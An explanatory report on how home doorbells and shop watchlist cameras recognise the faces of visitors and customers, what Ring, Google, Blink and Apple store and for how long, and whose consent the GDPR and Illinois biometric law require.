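# Face Recognition of Visitors and Customers: How Homes, Shops and Public Rooms Disclose It, How People React, and What the Law Requires

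## How a camera recognises people who have not been asked, and where this happens

In face recognition, a computer compares the face in a picture with faces it has stored and estimates whether any of them belongs to the same person. Most people know it from unlocking a phone, where the owner looks into the camera on purpose. Since the late 2010s, manufacturers have also built it into cameras that recognise people who have not chosen to look into them, such as doorbells that announce a visitor by name and shop cameras that alert staff when someone on a list of suspected thieves walks in. Most people in front of these cameras are bystanders, meaning visitors, couriers, customers and passers-by who neither own the camera nor agreed to it.

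Face recognition software has to measure the face of everyone in view to find the few people it has on file. Much of the argument about these systems, in law and among the people they scan, stems from this.

### The steps from a face to an alert

The first step is face detection, in which software searches the video frames for regions that look like a face and crops them out, regardless of whose face it is. Detection depends heavily on distance and angle. Alarm.com, an American company that sells home-security equipment through local dealers, says on its help page *Familiar Face Analytics* that its video doorbell detects faces at roughly three to five feet, works best when the camera can see both eyes, and may fail with people who approach too quickly.

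A neural network then converts the cropped face into a list of numbers called a face template, or faceprint. Two photographs of one person give similar lists, and photographs of two different people usually give less similar ones. Current networks learn their own measurements from very large collections of photographs, and a single number in a template seldom corresponds to a feature anyone could name. Early systems worked roughly as the Spokesman-Review's *About face* (2026) describes in its report on a system that scans everyone who enters a building in downtown Spokane, Washington. The article lists the distance between the eyes, the width of the lips and the tilt of the brow among the features that go into the template.

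The software next compares the new template with templates stored earlier. Storing a template is called enrolment, and the person whose face it represents need not take part. On the Alarm.com doorbell, the owner enrols a visitor by picking images from saved clips and typing a name; one image is enough to start, though the company recommends at least five. Apple's home system can use face images from the owner's photo library, if the owner opts in, or from earlier camera recordings, according to Apple's *HomeKit camera security*. A shop's watchlist is its collection of enrolled people whose arrival should trigger a warning.

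Each comparison gives a similarity score, and the system reports a match when the score exceeds a threshold. Real templates contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose they had three, and suppose a shop has enrolled a woman, Petra, after a theft, with the template (0.60, 0.80, 0.00). To score a new face, the software multiplies the first numbers of the two templates together, then the second, then the third, and adds the products. With templates scaled like these, the score is 1 if they are identical and falls as they diverge. Many real systems use this measure, called cosine similarity. On Monday Petra walks in facing the camera, and her new template is (0.80, 0.60, 0.00). The score is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.00 × 0.00 = 0.96.

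| Face at the door | Template | Score against Petra | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra, facing the camera | (0.80, 0.60, 0.00) | 0.96 | alert | alert |
| A stranger who resembles her | (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) | 0.80 | no alert | false alert |
| Petra in a cap, head turned | (0.64, 0.48, 0.60) | 0.77 | missed | alert |
| A stranger unlike her | (0.00, 0.60, 0.80) | 0.48 | no alert | no alert |

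With the threshold at 0.90, the shop flags no innocent customer but misses Petra on the day she wears a cap. At 0.70 it recognises her both times but also flags a stranger, which is a false alert. A threshold of 0.78 is worse than either, because the shop flags the stranger and still misses Petra in her cap. No setting gets all four faces right, because the stranger scores higher than Petra does in the cap. Changing the threshold only trades one mistake for the other, but better software or lighting can move the scores apart.

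Operators rarely publish their thresholds, but the British government does for some of its own deployments. Its transparency table *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* gives 0.64 for cameras at Holyhead, a ferry port in Wales. That number is meaningful only for the software that produced the scores, because 0.64 on another supplier's software may be far stricter or far looser.

When a score exceeds the threshold, the system sends an alert, such as a phone notification with a name at home or a message to staff in a shop. People then decide how to respond. Sainsbury's, the British supermarket chain, says that staff review every alert before anyone acts, the trade outlet Retail Systems reported in *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition rollout to 200 supermarkets*. Staff can also misidentify people. In February 2026, staff at a south London branch mistook a shopper, Warren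 Rajah, for somebody else and told him to leave. Facewatch, which supplies the system, said its software had raised no alert about him.

In the last step, the system stores or deletes the data. Sainsbury's says it immediately deletes the images of shoppers who do not match. The owner of an Alarm.com doorbell can switch off face recognition and choose "Delete all data", but old video clips remain, and any already labelled with a person's name keep the label.

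### Plain video, verification and identification

If a camera only records, a person has to look at the pictures to know who is there. Many home cameras also sort movement into categories, without identifying anybody. Apple's *View and record video from security cameras in Home on Mac* lists people, animals, vehicles and package deliveries as events that can start a recording. Face recognition is a separate setting in the same app, and it identifies people by name. The camera looks the same from the doorstep whether the setting is on or off, which is one reason why telling visitors about it is a separate problem.

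Engineers distinguish two uses of face recognition, verification and identification. Verification compares a face with one stored template to check a claimed identity, as when a phone checks that the person holding it is its owner. Identification compares a face with many stored templates to find out who the person is, even if they have not claimed an identity. Doorbells with face recognition and shop watchlists use identification.

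Apple's HomeView, a 7-inch display for the kitchen or hallway, went on sale on 13 November 2026. Apple says that it recognises up to six people and shows each one their own messages and calendar. This is identification on a small scale, and it also depends on the person's device. *Here's how HomeView's facial recognition works* (Miller, 2026) reports that Apple told the technology writer John Gruber that a user must have a registered personal device, that it must be on the home's Wi-Fi, and that its owner must have unlocked it recently. HomeView therefore only chooses among household members who set up the feature and whose phones are nearby, so a dinner guest cannot be included by accident. A doorbell cannot make this second check, because a courier's phone is not registered with the household.

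### Why strangers get a template too

The software can distinguish a watchlisted thief from any other customer only by computing a template of each face and comparing it with the watchlist. The number of templates it makes therefore depends on how many people walk past the camera, however short the watchlist is.

Alarm.com lets owners choose to receive an alert only when an unfamiliar person appears, and Apple's app shows either the visitor's name or a message that it does not recognise the person. The alert and the message both depend on a comparison that found no match.

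Government and police figures show how few scans lead to an alert or an arrest. Over three days and ten sailings in November 2025, the system at Holyhead compared 2,038 faces with a watchlist of 1,942 people. Those almost four million comparisons produced no alerts. Statewatch (2026), a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, relays a Guardian report that Essex police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, or about one for every 19,000 scans. In London, 1.7 million scans in the first four months of 2026 led to 44 arrests. Police look for rarer people than a supermarket does, so a shop's ratio will differ, but a shop also scans many people to find a few. Even a shop that deletes unmatched faces immediately has first made a template of each one.

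### Homes

By late 2026 face recognition was an ordinary option in home security. Amazon's Ring doorbells and Google's Nest cameras both offer it. In October 2026 Apple announced four cameras made by LG Electronics: a video doorbell, a floodlight camera, an outdoor camera and an indoor camera. All four recognise "familiar faces" if the household also owns an Apple device that can act as a home hub. Apple already offered this function on compatible cameras from other makers, but the new range is one that Apple itself recommends. Sales of the cameras start in December, and Information Age's *Apple unveils HomeView smart hub and home security devices* (2026) lists the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom as the launch countries. Apple's HomeView display is sold in more countries, but not in the European Union, where Apple's new Siri assistant lacks regulatory approval.

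These home systems are small; Alarm.com allows five familiar faces per account, on a single doorbell model. The company warns customers against using the feature on passers-by, but the software cannot determine whether a person three feet away is a guest or a neighbour cutting across the path.

Alarm.com sells its face recognition feature only in the United States, and does not offer it in Illinois, Texas or the city of Portland, Oregon, where it reads the law as prohibiting the capture and storage of biometric data.

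### Shops

Retail systems are far larger, because stores can pool their lists. Facewatch, which runs the largest such network in the United Kingdom, compares each shopper's face with a database of suspected offenders, including people suspected of offences at other retailers in the network, as Biometric Update's *Sainsbury’s triples Facewatch facial recognition deployment across UK stores* describes. Facewatch's clients include Budgens, Sports Direct, B&M and Home Bargains. Its chief executive, Nick Fisher, counted 55,462 alerts in May 2026, about 1,800 a day, and called the people behind them known offenders. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that the shops compile the lists themselves, so a person can be on one without any investigation or conviction. "Offender" here therefore means someone a shop has accused, whether or not they have been convicted.

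Sainsbury's is the best-documented case of growth. The BBC's *Sainsbury's to trial facial recognition to catch shoplifters* covered the start in September 2025, an eight-week trial of Facewatch in one London store and one Bath store. Five more London stores followed. By the middle of 2026 the system was running in more than 55 stores, and the company planned to add another 150 before Christmas. According to Neerman (2026), in *Sainsbury's sticks with facial recognition despite "false shoplifter" controversy*, the rollout was continuing in August despite the mistaken removal of Rajah.

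Sainsbury's bases its case for expansion on the early trial. In *Purpose in action*, it reports 46% less theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour in the trial stores, and says that 92% of offenders did not return. These are the retailer's own figures, from two shops. Without comparable shops that lacked the cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused, or how many thieves went to another supermarket. If Sainsbury's counted returns with the same system, the 92% may also be too high, because the count would leave out returning thieves whom the software failed to recognise.

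*Grocery Outlet uses facial recognition technology at some Bay Area stores* (Yu, 2026) reported in July 2026 that some of the discount grocer's branches around San Francisco use software called SAFR Guard to spot people on retailers' watchlists. The stores tell customers this on a small sign near the entrance.

Sainsbury's uses live matching, which scans faces as people come in and alerts staff within moments. Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain, uses retrospective matching, which applies the same steps to recorded images after the event. It began with 40 stores and a crime-reporting platform from the company Auror. Biometric Update reported from Tesco's announcement that the stores send CCTV footage of thefts and serious incidents to a central security hub, where trained staff can run face recognition on still images to identify a suspect. On 30 November 2026 Big Brother Watch (2026)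 drew attention to a Daily Mail report that Tesco would extend this to about 3,000 stores.

If staff use the tool only on stills from an incident, the software needs templates of the people in those stills and in the reference collection, but not of a shopper who just came in for milk. That protection depends on how staff use the tool. The same software could search a whole day's footage for one face, and it would then have to measure the face of everyone who came through the door. A shop with this software could run such a search on any video it keeps. Big Brother Watch opposes the Tesco plan as well, and says that errors and misuse in such systems have led shops to wrongly blacklist hundreds of people.

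### Other public rooms

Venues other than shops also use face recognition, and their watchlists need not concern crime. In 2022 the company that runs Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, drew wide attention by using face recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it. The lawyers had tickets, and no one suspected them of wrongdoing. The technique was the same one that a supermarket uses against thieves.

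Suppliers and shops defend these systems on grounds of convenience and safety. Apple promotes face recognition as a way to know who is at the door, and Sainsbury's says its staff should never feel at risk at work. Campaigners object that the people scanned never agreed to it. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, called the scans "Orwellian identity checks" and complained that innocent people would face them while buying bread or nappies. Data-protection regulators ask whether a particular use is necessary, or whether a guard, a locked cabinet or an ordinary camera would have been enough.

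## What home cameras do with visitors' faces

A home camera that recognises visitors must store faces, and makers differ on whose faces they keep, where and for how long. Ring, Amazon's doorbell brand, is the easiest to follow in detail because it publishes its settings and has answered written questions about them from a US senator and from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. Ring began releasing its feature, Familiar Faces, to American customers on 9 December 2025, the day it published *Introducing Familiar Faces* (2025). British customers followed in April 2026, according to *Your Ring doorbell just unlocked a clever upgrade* (Brown, 2026).

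### One courier at a Ring doorbell

Ring's face recognition feature, Familiar Faces, is off by default, so when a courier comes to the door, the owner's phone shows only that a person is there. *Familiar Faces (beta)*, Ring's help page for American customers, explains how to turn it on. The owner needs a paid subscription and a high-resolution camera (2K or 4K). In the app, the owner agrees to Ring's AI features and switches Familiar Faces on, and must do so again for any camera added later. Only the account owner can do this.

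The following Tuesday Dan walks up the path, straight towards the camera, and stops, which gives the software about the best view it can get. A 2K camera can recognise people at up to 9 feet (3 metres) and a 4K camera at up to 13 feet (4 metres). Ring warns that hats, helmets, scarves and poor light reduce accuracy, and that people are harder to recognise when they walk across the view than when they walk towards the camera. Someone on a pavement ten metres away is out of range, but in a block of flats, or a terrace where the front door opens onto the street, neighbours and passers-by come as close as Dan does.

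Once the owner has switched the feature on, Ring automatically saves a photo of Dan when the camera detects his face and adds it to the owner's Familiar Faces library as an unnamed profile. The owner can decide afterwards whether to name him. Alarm.com instead leaves enrolment to the owner.

The library holds 50 profiles, and unnamed ones count towards the limit. A doorbell that detects two new faces a day would fill it in 25 days, before Ring had deleted the first of them. The app then prompts the owner to delete profiles before it can add more. On a busy street, much of the library could be people the owner has never met.

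The owner can now type in Dan's name, either in the library or from the clip of his visit. Ring's launch post gives regular delivery drivers as an example of people to label. Once Dan is labelled, the owner's phone shows "Dan at Front Door" when he arrives. The owner can mute these alerts, but Ring still recognises Dan and saves each visit under his name. Other people who share the account also see his name in their notifications.

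Ring also lets the owner filter the video history by person. Customers can keep video for up to 180 days, so an owner with the longest setting could see about 25 of Dan's Tuesday visits at once, each with its arrival time. An ordinary doorbell camera holds the same clips, but someone would have to watch them all to find him. For a cleaner or carer who works at the house, the filtered history amounts to an attendance record.

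### How long Ring keeps a face

Ring deletes an unnamed profile after 30 days without recognition. Each delivery Dan makes restarts the count, so if he comes every Tuesday, his profile never expires, even if the owner never opens the library. If a canvasser visits only once, Ring deletes the profile after a month.

Ring also deletes a named profile, including the person's name and face template, if the camera has not recognised them for 180 days, according to the British version of its help page *Familiar Faces (beta)*.

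Ring has described these periods differently elsewhere. In a letter of 21 November 2025 to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, Ring (2025) wrote that it stores the data for a named face until the customer deletes it and removes unnamed faces after 30 days. The letter did not mention that a new visit restarts the count. In the answers that EFF published, Ring gave the limit for unnamed faces as the customer's own video storage period, which can be 30 to 180 days. The company may have changed its policy after the letter, or it may apply different rules in different countries. The difference is large for anyone with a name in the library, because under the rule in the letter a cleaner who left in 2026 could still be there in 2036.

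An owner can delete a profile at any time, which removes the template and the images that Ring uses for recognition. If the owner deletes Dan's profile, the camera still scans him on his next delivery. Ring can no longer recognise him, so it creates a new unnamed profile, as it does for any new face the camera sees clearly. To keep him out of the library for good, the owner has to turn the feature off on that camera or delete his profile after every visit.

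### What happens in the cloud

A camera's maker can compute face templates on a device in the home or on its own servers. Ring told EFF that its Familiar Faces feature "happens in the cloud, not on the device", and that it encrypts the data in storage and in transit. Encryption protects the data from someone who steals a disk or taps the connection, but Ring's software must still read the pictures to measure the faces in them.

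Ring offers end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from viewing the video because only phones and tablets that the owner has approved can unlock it. According to Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, police cannot then obtain footage from Ring even with a legal order, though they can serve one on the owner. Turning on encryption disables face recognition, along with person detection, shared accounts and AI video search, so a household that wants names in its alerts has to leave its video readable by Ring.

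Markey asked whether Amazon shares biometric data, including the results of face recognition, with law enforcement. Ring referred him to its published guidelines and did not answer yes or no. Ring did say that it cannot give police a live view from a customer's camera, and that it does not share biometric data through its Neighbors Public Safety Service, which 2,723 police departments use to communicate with residents. When Ring receives a binding legal demand for a customer's information, it notifies the account owner before it complies, unless the law forbids this or there are clear signs of illegal conduct. Dan would hear of the demand only if the owner told him.

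EFF also asked Ring whether it could list every camera that had detected a particular face if the authorities compelled it to. Ring answered "No." If twenty homes on Dan's courier round use Familiar Faces, he may have twenty profiles, one in each owner's account, and a company that could search across them could reconstruct his working day. Ring says it isolates its databases, but it holds all the profiles on its servers, so the protection depends on its software design, which it could change without altering the doorbells.

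Ring told Markey that it does not use its customers' biometric data to train its models, except where participants have expressly consented, for example in beta trials. Dan is not a customer, so that statement does not clearly cover him. Ring's answer to EFF covers him, because there Ring ruled out training on any biometric data from Familiar Faces.

### Google, Blink and Apple

Google's Nest cameras offer a similar feature to Google Home Premium subscribers. When the camera detects an unfamiliar face, the app asks whether the household knows the person and offers to save them. Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* says the company also uses "additional signals (body size, clothing color, etc.)" when a face is not visible. This is a recent change, as an earlier version of the page, *Familiar face detection*, does not mention these signals, and Hall (2026) reported in June, in *Google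 Home cameras will soon recognise you through your fashion sense*, that they were coming.

The change weakens one of the few defences a visitor has, which is hiding their face. A Ring camera is likely to leave someone who turns away or wears a scarf unnamed, but a Nest camera may still match them to a name in the library. Clothing is a weak clue because people change it daily and couriers from one firm often wear the same colours. Google does not explain how much weight it gives to these signals, so an owner cannot tell whether the name in an alert came from a face or from clothing.

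Google stores face data in different places depending on the camera model. Newer Nest cameras keep it in their internal memory, including the details of build and clothing. Older models, which owners set up in the separate Nest app, send it to the cloud, where Google says it encrypts the data and does not access it. Walmart's onn-brand cameras, which also work with Google's system, keep face data in the cloud too. All the Nest cameras in a home share one face library, so if the front doorbell can recognise a visitor, the living-room camera can too.

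Blink, Amazon's cheaper camera brand, calls its version Known Faces. Blink's *AI Feature* describes much the same system as Ring's, with cloud storage, 50 profiles and automatic unnamed entries. The system works on lower-resolution cameras, down to 720p, and performs best at distances of half a metre to 3 metres. Blink is clearer than Ring about what happens when an owner turns recognition off. The camera stops identifying people, but unnamed profiles remain for 30 days and named ones for 180. An owner who wants them gone immediately has to delete them separately.

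Apple's system recognizes faces inside the home. The camera sends its video over the local network to a home hub, such as an Apple TV or a HomePod speaker, which looks for faces. Apple stores the names and face images in iCloud, its online storage service, under end-to-end encryption. In its October launch announcement, carried in MacDailyNews' *Apple unveils Apple Home Collection, a new lineup of smart home accessories* (2026), Apple promises that neither it nor LG, which makes the new cameras, can read the data. A camera system can therefore offer both face recognition and end-to-end encryption if a device in the house does the computing. Ring's customers have to choose between the two because Ring recognizes faces on its servers.

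Home cameras can let a household see and name visitors' faces. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for an older version of the software explains that visitors the system cannot identify appear in a list headed "Recent", where the owner can add a name such as "Mail Carrier". People wearing face masks do not appear in the list. With access to the owner's photo library, the system can also recognise people on their first visit. The owner can choose whether these names appear in everyone's alerts or only in their own.

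| | Ring | Google | Blink | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the maker computes templates | Its cloud | Not stated | Not stated | Home hub |
| Where it stores face data | Its cloud | Camera memory (newer Nest); cloud (older Nest, onn) | Its cloud | iCloud, end-to-end encrypted |
| Automatic deletion | Unnamed after 30 days without recognition; all after 180 (British page) | No period given | Unnamed after 30 days without recognition; all after 180 | No period given |
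| Places excluded | Illinois, Texas, Portland (Oregon), Quebec | Illinois | Illinois, Texas, Portland (Oregon), Quebec | None listed |
| Advice to owners on consent | Good idea to notify people; check whether the law requires consent | Get permission before saving a face, where the law requires it | Notify people; check whether the law requires explicit consent | None in the Home guide |

The exclusions follow local biometric laws. Google described its own in Illinois as a precaution.

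All four makers require a paid plan for face recognition. Apple requires iCloud+, its storage subscription. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Home App* lists the limits as one camera on the 50-gigabyte plan, five on the 200-gigabyte plan and any number on plans of 2 terabytes or more. Ring tells its American customers that it stops recognising people when the subscription ends and deletes every profile 30 days later.

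### Amazon's case, and the people it leaves out

Amazon defends Familiar Faces as an optional convenience. In the letter to Markey, Ring called face recognition "a common feature in smart security cameras and therefore one that customers expect". An owner who labels family members no longer gets an alert each time one of them comes home, and so notices unusual visits. The owner chooses whether to use the feature, whom to name and when to delete them.

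For its British launch, Amazon's *Introducing Familiar Faces* added the example of a parent who learns at once that a teenager is back from school. TechRadar's *Who goes there?* suggested muting alerts for a gardener or window cleaner while they work. After a few months of use, a reviewer in T3's *Ring’s latest AI feature* called Familiar Faces one of the best smart security features they had tried. Owners of these doorbells complain about constant alerts, and a doorbell that names family members partly solves this.

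Because recognition sometimes fails, Ring suggests that owners keep alerts on for everyone "for maximum security". An owner who follows this advice sees names in the alerts but does not get fewer alerts. Ring says that it tests its models on people of different genders, ethnicities and ages, but it told Markey that it does not publish the results. Customers therefore have no error rate to consult when deciding whether to mute alerts for people the camera recognizes.

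The benefit also depends mostly on recognising people who live in the house or visit often, and the owner can ask their permission. The software has to measure Dan's face as well, but it could discard the result as soon as it found no match, as Sainsbury's says it does with shoppers. Ring keeps the result for 30 days so that the owner can name him later, which is convenient but not necessary for the benefit Amazon claims, which is fewer alerts.

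In his letter, Markey asked how Ring would get informed consent from everyone whose biometric data it captures, including passers-by, delivery workers and guests. Ring replied that customers agree to follow the law when they use its products, and that the app reminds them that the law may require consent. Markey also asked how Amazon notifies people who approach a house that uses the feature. Ring referred him to the same answer, so the reminder in the owner's app is all it offers in place of a notice to visitors. When EFF asked whether Ring would seek consent from anyone other than camera owners, Ring again pointed to the reminder. EFF also asked Ring to promise that the feature would always stay off by default. Ring replied only that customers control whether to turn it on.

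The reminder appears when owners switch the feature on, so those who never read the help page may still see it. Ring gave neither Markey nor EFF a figure for how many owners then speak to their visitors. EFF objects that the feature scans everyone who approaches, including postal workers, political canvassers and children selling cookies, and argues that many American biometric laws make the company responsible for getting consent. Plaintiffs have since taken the issue to court. *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* (Hale, 2026) covered a class action against Ring in June, and *This Popular Video Doorbell Feature Is Leading To Lawsuits* (Hawkins, 2026) covered complaints about both Ring and Google in September.

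Ring gives American and British owners different advice about its face recognition feature. Ring tells Americans that it is "always a good idea" to notify people whose faces they save, and that some laws require owners to get visitors' consent before turning the feature on. It recommends that British owners tell people that the feature is processing their facial data, and warns that special conditions apply to consent from children and other vulnerable people. It also tells British owners that visitors may withdraw their consent at any time, and that the owner must then remove their profile "without delay".

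The British wording gives Dan a stronger position on paper, but it fits badly with how the feature works. Visitors can only withdraw consent they have given, and the software profiles a new courier before the owner can ask for it. An owner could ask friends and a regular cleaner in advance, but not whoever delivers the next parcel. If Dan does withdraw consent, the owner can delete his profile, but the doorbell will enrol him again the next time he comes.

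### Questions to ask about any home camera

An owner can answer most of these from the app and the maker's help pages. A visitor usually has to ask the owner.

- Is face recognition on? Check each camera separately. The setting may be called Familiar Faces, Known Faces, Face Recognition or, on cameras from the American maker Arlo, Person Recognition.
- Does the system store only people the owner has chosen, or every face it sees? A list headed "new", "recent" or "unnamed" means that it is keeping strangers, and the owner can look through it to see who they are.
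- Does it use anything besides the face, such as build or clothing?
- Where does the maker compute and store the templates? If turning on end-to-end encryption disables recognition, the maker's servers probably need to read the video.
- When does a face expire, and does another visit restart the count? Find out, too, what remains after the owner turns the feature off. Arlo has an option to disable recognition and erase everything, which deletes the images within 24 hours.
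- After a deletion, will the camera enrol the same person on the next visit, and will old clips keep the name? Blink changes the label on past clips to "Person", while Alarm.com leaves the name in place.
- Who else can see the names, and does the maker train its software on the pictures? Arlo says that it does not use them to train its general model.
- Does the maker offer the feature at this address, and what does it tell owners to do about consent?

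## Who is responsible for a home camera, and whose consent the law requires

Ring and Google remind camera owners that they may need visitors' consent, but neither company asks visitors for it. Whether the owner is legally responsible for getting consent, and whether the company shares that responsibility, depends on where the home is. In Britain and the European Union, one general law covers almost everyone who makes a face template, with an exemption for private households. In the United States, the rules vary by state, and many states have no biometric law that would let a visitor sue.

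### When a face becomes biometric data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. After leaving the EU, Britain kept a nearly identical law, called the UK GDPR, with the same article numbers.

Any clip in which someone could recognise Dan, the courier at the Ring doorbell, is personal data. Biometric data is a narrower category. Under Article 4(14), it must result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, and it must allow or confirm their unique identification. Under Recital 51, an explanatory note that precedes the articles, a photograph is biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow this. The video of Dan is therefore ordinary personal data, and the template Ring computes from it is biometric data. An unnamed profile is very probably biometric data too, because Article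 4(14) does not require a name and the software can pick Dan out from every other visitor, even though the owner may not know who he is.

Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely unless one of ten exceptions applies. Most of them concern matters such as medical care, employment law and archives. One covers data that people have obviously made public themselves. According to the 2020 guidelines on video devices from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's national regulators, this does not include a face just because someone walks into a camera's range, since doing so does not show an intention to publish sensitive data. British law also allows some processing to prevent crime. Shops rely on that condition, but an owner who wants to know which courier has arrived can hardly do so and is left with explicit consent.

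Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. For biometric data, the person must also put it into a statement, such as a signature, a ticked box or a recorded "yes". Walking up to a door or ringing the bell is not a statement. People must be able to refuse without suffering for it, which a courier cannot do if refusing means failing to deliver the parcel. Whoever relies on the consent must be able to prove it and make it as easy to withdraw as to give. A sign that reads "by approaching this door you agree to face recognition" therefore informs Dan but does not obtain his consent.

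The Board's guidelines describe a hotel that wants its cameras to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have given explicit consent, but the Board considers the system unlawful unless every other guest in view has consented too, because the software must measure everyone's face to find the VIPs. The same reasoning applies to a doorbell that scans visitors when only the household has agreed to face recognition. For building entrances, the Board suggests a system that stays off until someone who has already consented starts it, for example by pressing a button. Ring's cameras instead save a profile whenever they detect a face clearly enough. The guidelines do not bind British courts or regulators, but they interpret the same wording that British law uses.

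### The household exemption

None of these duties applies to an owner who qualifies for the household exemption in Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR, which covers what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Labelling friends in a private photo album is exempt, even if the software recognises their faces.

The leading case on home cameras concerned a Czech homeowner, František Ryneš. After unknown people had broken his windows several times, he fixed a camera under the eaves of his house in October 2007. It recorded his own entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, on a hard disk that only he could open. Within days someone broke another window with a catapult. Ryneš gave the recording to the police, who identified two suspects, and one of them challenged the camera's legality. The Czech data-protection office found that Ryneš had broken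 the law by filming people on the footpath without their consent and without telling them. He appealed, and a Czech court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the household exemption covered his camera.

In December 2014 (case C-212/13), the Court of Justice strictly interpreted the exemption for "purely" personal or household activity. The owner of a camera that covers a public space, "even partially", cannot claim the exemption, because the camera points outwards from the owner's private setting. The judges decided the case under the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the GDPR contains the same exemption in almost the same words.

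Although the court denied Ryneš the exemption, it added that an owner's interest in protecting his property, his health and his family's lives could still justify the filming. That argument works for plain video, which needs only an ordinary legal basis under Article 6, such as a legitimate interest. Face recognition also falls under Article 9, which contains no general exception for legitimate interests. An owner can therefore often defend filming the street, but needs people's explicit consent if the camera also recognises them.

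Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, applies much the same test in its guidance on home CCTV. Owners have data-protection duties if their cameras capture a neighbour's garden, a shared path or the street, but not if the cameras capture only their own house and garden. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a county court judge in Oxford applied the UK GDPR to a man whose Ring devices recorded video and audio of his neighbour. She accepted the doorbell's video, which caught the neighbour only in passing, but found that the microphones picked up conversations from too far away. None of the devices recognised faces, and a county court judgment does not bind other courts.

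*Ryneš* left open whether a doorbell's face recognition can be judged separately from its video. The video may take in the whole street, while the software recognises people only within three or four metres, so an owner with a long front path could argue that the recognition happens only on their property. But the Court of Justice looked at what the camera covered, and turning on recognition does not change that. An owner whose door opens onto the pavement cannot make this argument. Other owners may be able to keep the exemption by tilting the camera or blocking out the street in the app.

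### Owner, supplier or both

The GDPR's household exemption covers only the household. Recital 18 confirms that the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. Such a company's duties depend on its role. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and must have a legal justification for doing so. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and under its instructions, and has lighter duties, such as keeping the data secure. Parties that decide together why and how to process data are joint controllers.

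A supplier can reasonably argue that the owner is the only controller. The owner bought the camera, pointed it at the path, turned on Familiar Faces and typed in "Dan". Ring stores and compares the templates so that the owner can get named alerts. The European Data Protection Board accepts that customers can be controllers even when they choose a standard service whose terms the supplier wrote. Ring has never published a full legal argument for this view, but its conduct fits it. EFF (2025) asked Ring how it would legally justify processing the data of people who do not own its cameras, and whether the feature would come to Europe and to the American states that require opt-in consent. Ring answered both questions by saying that it expects customers to use its products lawfully.

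The argument for treating Ring as a controller is that it made the important decisions. In its guidance on controllers, the Board lets a processor choose technical details such as software, but reserves for the controller the choice of whose data to process, which data and how long to keep it. Ring designed the feature to save every face it detects clearly and set the periods after which profiles expire. The owner can accept that design or leave the feature off. Amazon also profits from the feature, which it sells as part of a subscription.

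The Court of Justice has readily found shared responsibility. In 2018 it held that the administrator of a Facebook fan page was a joint controller with Facebook, although the administrator received only anonymous statistics. A year later, in *Fashion ID*, it divided responsibility by stage. A clothing shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. By analogy, the owner and Ring would share responsibility for capturing Dan's face and sending it to the cloud, and Ring alone would be responsible for any further use for its own purposes.

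When face templates are stored in the supplier's cloud, the camera's owner and the supplier are most likely joint controllers, and neither could then avoid the need for Dan's consent by saying the other is responsible. The argument for joint control is weaker against Apple, whose system computes templates on a hub in the home and stores them in a form that Apple cannot read. For Google's newer Nest cameras, which keep face data in their own memory, the argument is stronger than it is against Apple but weaker than it is for cloud storage.

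No British or EU regulator appears to have published a decision on a face-recognising doorbell by early December 2026, so these conclusions rest on guidance and judgments about other technology. Amazon's British launch material contains prompts that tell owners to get visitors' explicit consent where the law requires it, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*. The law does require it if the doorbell covers the pavement, but the prompts leave owners to find that out themselves.

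### Illinois, Texas, Virginia and Quebec

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. Biometric Update's *The fight over Ring's new facial recognition feature* describes a mix of state laws and city ordinances, with two states posing the greatest legal risk to companies.

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008. Before a private company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and how long it will keep the data. It must then get a written release, meaning the person's written agreement. The law protects anyone whose face the company scans, whether or not they are a customer. People can sue without showing further harm, and a court can award $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

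In 2023 the Supreme Court of Illinois held that a new claim arises each time a company scans the same person, so those sums could multiply with every scan. If Dan had passed twenty Ring cameras in Chicago once a week for a year, he would have been scanned 1,040 times and could have claimed $1.04 million, at $1,000 a scan. In August 2024 the legislature changed the rule. A person can now recover only once when a company collects the same biometric identifier by the same method, so Dan's claim would be $1,000 or $5,000. A company that scanned a million people in Illinois without releases would still face claims of at least $1 billion. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature is enough for a release.

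Michelle Wise sued Ring under BIPA on behalf of a proposed class of people who did not own its doorbells, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Miller Shah's *Alarm Bells Ring* reports that she alleged Ring had collected face data without consent and without the retention policy the law requires, and that in August 2022 a federal judge in Seattle, John Coughenour, refused to dismiss the suit. The judge decided only that the allegations, if true, could break the law.

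A company might still have a defence under BIPA if its face measurements cannot identify anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who had never used Facebook sued because its software had measured his face in friends' photographs. The federal appeals court for the western states agreed that BIPA protects non-users, but ruled for Meta because Facebook's temporary measurements of non-users could not identify them. Ring's unnamed profiles look different, because Ring stores them for weeks so that the camera can recognise the same person next time.

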